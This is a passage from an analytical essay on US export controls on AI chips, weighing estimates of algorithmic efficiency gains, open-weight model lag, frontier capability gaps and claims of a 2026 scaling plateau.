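Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, reports estimates of *a* from 3 to 60. The upper figure matches the headline of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares several lower estimates. The estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) and a best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood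 driver of AI progress* fall between those lower estimates and 60.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 | *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* |
| Price of running open models at a fixed score on a science test, adjusted for cheaper hardware | 3.2 | 1.5–6.8 | *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* |
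| Training compute at a fixed level of general capability | 6 | 1–50 | Ho and colleagues |
| All training, including the stages after pretraining | 10 | 2–50 | Epoch AI |
| Least compute needed to match an earlier model, 2023–2025 | 16 or 60, depending on the averaging | 2–200, for a forecast of 20 | MIRI |

The ranges are not strictly comparable because some are 80 percent intervals and others are 90 or 95 percent. Epoch AI also recalculated the estimate in the first row with newer data and got a wider range of 1.5 to 64.

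The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The lowest figure in the table leaves out the later stages of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. These stages have become much more important since 2023. MIRI's figures include them and measure what the post calls catch-up. For each score on a set of benchmarks, the author found the least compute any model had used so far to reach it and tracked how quickly that amount fell. This definition is the most relevant for export controls, because a country denied chips only has to repeat what somebody else has done.

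It is also a noisy measure of progress. At one score the compute requirement fell 30,000-fold a year, and at another it only halved. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic called the method unreliable and blamed the high average on two models whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for poor algorithms. When the author removed both, the average fell from 57 to 44 but the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew that objection. The critic still thought the results were too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks. But the critic's own forecast for one score implied a 13-fold fall in a year, which the author also considered quite likely.

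A country denied chips may not get the full benefit of these gains. Some of them come from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Estimates of efficiency often count only the small model's compute. Distillation is a shortcut for a country that can get the larger model's output, and chip controls don't prevent it. But someone has to train the larger model first, so distillation is more useful for catching up with the leading developers than for overtaking them.

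Other gains may depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared old and new model designs in small experiments. Switching to a modern design cut the compute requirement by a factor of 6.3 in a tiny training run and by a factor of 26 in one 30 times as large. Extrapolating to runs the size of 2023's, the paper attributes 88 percent of the total gain (measured on a logarithmic scale) to two innovations. If this is right, a country limited to small training runs benefits less from each innovation. Chip controls would then reduce a as well as F, and the delays in the table would be too short. But the largest experiments were about five orders of magnitude smaller than the 2023 runs, so this is a long extrapolation.

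Companies also keep some of their methods secret. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. A country under export controls with good engineers and few chips could be among the most efficient developers or the least efficient.

### How far open models are behind

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run them. According to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), cheaper open-weight models have matched expensive proprietary ones after a short delay, often less than a year. The formula gives a similar delay for a tenfold difference in compute if *a* is 6 or more.

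The agreement is not strong evidence for the formula. Nobody outside the companies knows most of the compute ratios, and some open-weight developers are American and can buy any chip they like. Chinese developers have also used American chips, as Bloomfield and Gordon (2026) note in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*. The Chinese lag would probably have been longer under stricter controls.

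Open models also limit how long restrictions on training compute can delay another country's access to a capability. Barnett notes that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run, and that the weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Once somebody publishes a model with a given capability, a country under export controls doesn't have to train its own. If this happens nine months after an American company first reaches the capability, the delay is nine months at most, even if the formula gives 15 months.

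### The gap between rivals at the frontier

A country may want the best model in the world instead of a model that can do some particular task. Suppose that capability rises with the logarithm of compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

The slope k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If two countries have the same algorithms and data, the capability gap between them is k × ln(C₁/C₂), where C₁ and C₂ are their amounts of compute.

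Ho and colleagues combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability and estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. At that value, a tenfold advantage in compute adds 0.39 units, about the difference between OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5. The best models were improving by 0.55 units a year, so this is roughly eight months of progress. Estimates of k from the individual LLaMA families range from 0.12 to 0.20, which puts the advantage at six to ten months.

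The paper also converts its scale into a time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a person) that a model completes in about half of its attempts. By that measure, the model from the country with ten times the compute can handle tasks about four times as long. If k fell by half, the gap would shrink to 0.19 units, and the tasks would be only twice as long. If k fell to zero, extra compute would give no advantage.

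The lead in time can stay the same even if the slope falls. If k halves while compute and efficiency grow as fast as before, the leader's progress also slows by half, so the smaller gap still takes eight months to cross. A government that wants American models to be much better than Chinese ones would lose something from this kind of plateau, but one that mainly wants to reach each new capability eight months earlier would not, as long as progress continued.

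Efficiency also has a different effect in a race. A higher a shortens the delay in reaching a fixed capability, but in a race, better algorithms that both sides can use improve both sides' models equally, so the gap in capability stays the same.

Fogelson and colleagues generalize this distinction. If a measure of performance has a maximum, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, a developer with slowly growing compute eventually catches up with one whose compute grows faster, because both approach the maximum. If the measure has no maximum, the gap can last forever, provided that performance grows fast enough with compute. The logarithmic model above easily meets that condition.

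Their example is two programmers who use AI. One checks the model's work every few hours and only needs it to be right for that long. Once cheap models are accurate enough, they have no reason to pay for a better one. The other wants the model to work alone for as long as possible, so they always benefit from an improvement. In chess, any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat human players gains nothing from a supercomputer.

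They conclude that compute controls can only delay capabilities of the first kind but can preserve a lasting gap in the second. Some dangerous uses of AI, such as automating a phishing campaign or guiding a novice through steps toward a biological weapon, belong mostly to the first kind because the harm comes largely from crossing a threshold. But an attacker who wants to strike more targets, or to adapt to defenders who also use AI, may always want a better model.

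Three of the same researchers had earlier taken a stronger position in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025). They compared a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with one whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year, measuring performance by how well each model predicts text. On their main assumptions, the performance gap peaks a little over three years after $1,000 was enough to train a leading model, then shrinks. With an older estimate of the returns to compute, it peaks after about ten years. They concluded that American controls on GPUs might not keep frontier capabilities from spreading.

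Gundlach and colleagues were less certain about models that compete against one another or that learn from their own attempts instead of from human text. Much recent progress has come from models that learn from their own attempts.

### Had progress stopped by February 2026?

Mark MacCarthy's *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (Brookings, 2026) uses the idea of a plateau to defend the H200 decision. MacCarthy starts from historian Chris Miller's account, in which the 2022 controls reflected a belief that more compute would keep producing better AI. If superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every kind of thinking, was only a few years away and required the best American chips, delaying China for those years could have given the United States a permanent advantage.

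By February 2026, MacCarthy thought that scaling "seems to have hit a wall". He expected future progress to come from useful applications, and noted that some industry analysts already regarded the leading models as commodities. The Chinese company Zhipu had also released GLM-5, which he said was similar to Anthropic's products at coding and relied entirely on Chinese chips. If he was right, the main effect of strict controls would be to make American companies lose their sales in the world's largest chip market.

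Results since then do not support the claim that progress had stopped. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the method of Ho and colleagues on a different scale. Epoch's September 2026 page on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is a gain of about 16 points a year, slightly faster than the average of 14 since September 2024.

Other tests show large gains too. The testing organization METR put GPT-5's time horizon at 214 minutes in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). In May it reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score was about 5 percent in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version in September 2026,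 according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

These results are evidence against a general plateau, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from compute. The newer models had different training data and methods, and may have spent longer on each problem. Epoch AI observed in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely explanation. So MacCarthy may have been wrong about progress but right that larger training runs were bringing smaller gains. But if training compute hardly grew that year, the results can't show what further growth would have achieved.

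The longer record suggests that compute matters a great deal at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* attributes most progress there to training compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold over the period it studied. Algorithms that all developers shared improved efficiency by a factor of only 7.5. The paper concludes that a developer is unlikely to keep the lead without rapidly growing compute. Yet the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000. The data therefore fit both models, because followers can reach old capabilities with little compute while leaders need a great deal to reach new ones.

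People may also mistake ordinary diminishing returns for a sign that more compute has stopped improving models. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that, under a standard scaling law, a developer needs about 90 times as much training compute to halve a model's error rate. Returns were already diminishing that steeply when progress was fast. Moving compute to inference does not avoid the problem, since Fogelson and colleagues report that extra inference has so far brought sharply diminishing returns on METR's time horizon.

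### What controls could do on a plateau

If MacCarthy's plateau arrives and extra training compute adds almost no capability, a country with a tenth of the chips could train a model nearly as good as the best. The main security argument for the controls would then be much weaker, but their commercial costs would remain.

*US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, also concludes that controls would help less if AI progress is slow, but for a different reason. It argues that controls could give the United States an advantage if transformative AI arrives within two or three years. If that takes a decade or more, China will probably have its own chip industry, partly because of the controls.

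But ICLE's case for controls on the short timeline is that they limit China's ability to deploy advanced AI at scale, and this effect does not depend on having a better model. Suppose both countries have the same model and each copy needs eight chips. A country with 8 million chips can run a million copies at once, and a country with 800,000 can run 100,000. If engineers find a way to run the model on four chips, both numbers double and the ratio is still ten to one, regardless of the slope k or the efficiency gain a.

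The value of those extra copies depends on the task. A company with ten times as many copies can serve about ten times as many customers, but a million copies searching the same program for flaws may find few flaws that 100,000 copies would miss. And if a single copy can do serious harm, limiting the number of copies offers little protection.

A shortage of chips for inference could also ease. Gundlach and colleagues conservatively estimate that the size of model a user can run for a fixed price grows about ninefold a year. If demand grew more slowly than that, China would eventually have enough chips for all the work its users wanted done, and denying it more chips would have little effect. So far, though, demand for chips has kept growing. Fogelson and colleagues leave open how much an actor would earn from doing more tasks with the same model.

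Compute is also useful for research. According to Epoch AI, many new ideas look good in small experiments but fail in large ones, so a country short of chips may find it harder to discover its own improvements.

Another reply is that even a short lead can be valuable. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that efficiency gains help the developer with the most compute reach new capabilities, as well as helping followers reach old ones, so that developer tends to discover a dangerous capability before others have it. If the capability is breaking into common software, the developer can warn the software's makers, who then have until a follower catches up to fix the flaws. Eleven months would be enough to fix many of them, but probably not those in equipment that owners seldom update.

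Gundlach and colleagues call such a period a "governance window", in which trusted organizations can study powerful models and design safety procedures. They also warn that the window lets small groups accumulate power. Competition can also make a small lead valuable. If a government awards a contract to the developer of the best-performing model, a developer whose model is only slightly better wins the whole contract.

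But the value of a short lead depends on further progress. While models keep improving, the leader gets each new capability eight or eleven months before the country denied chips. If models stopped improving, that country would catch up, and restricting its training compute could not put it behind again because there would be no new capabilities to reach first.
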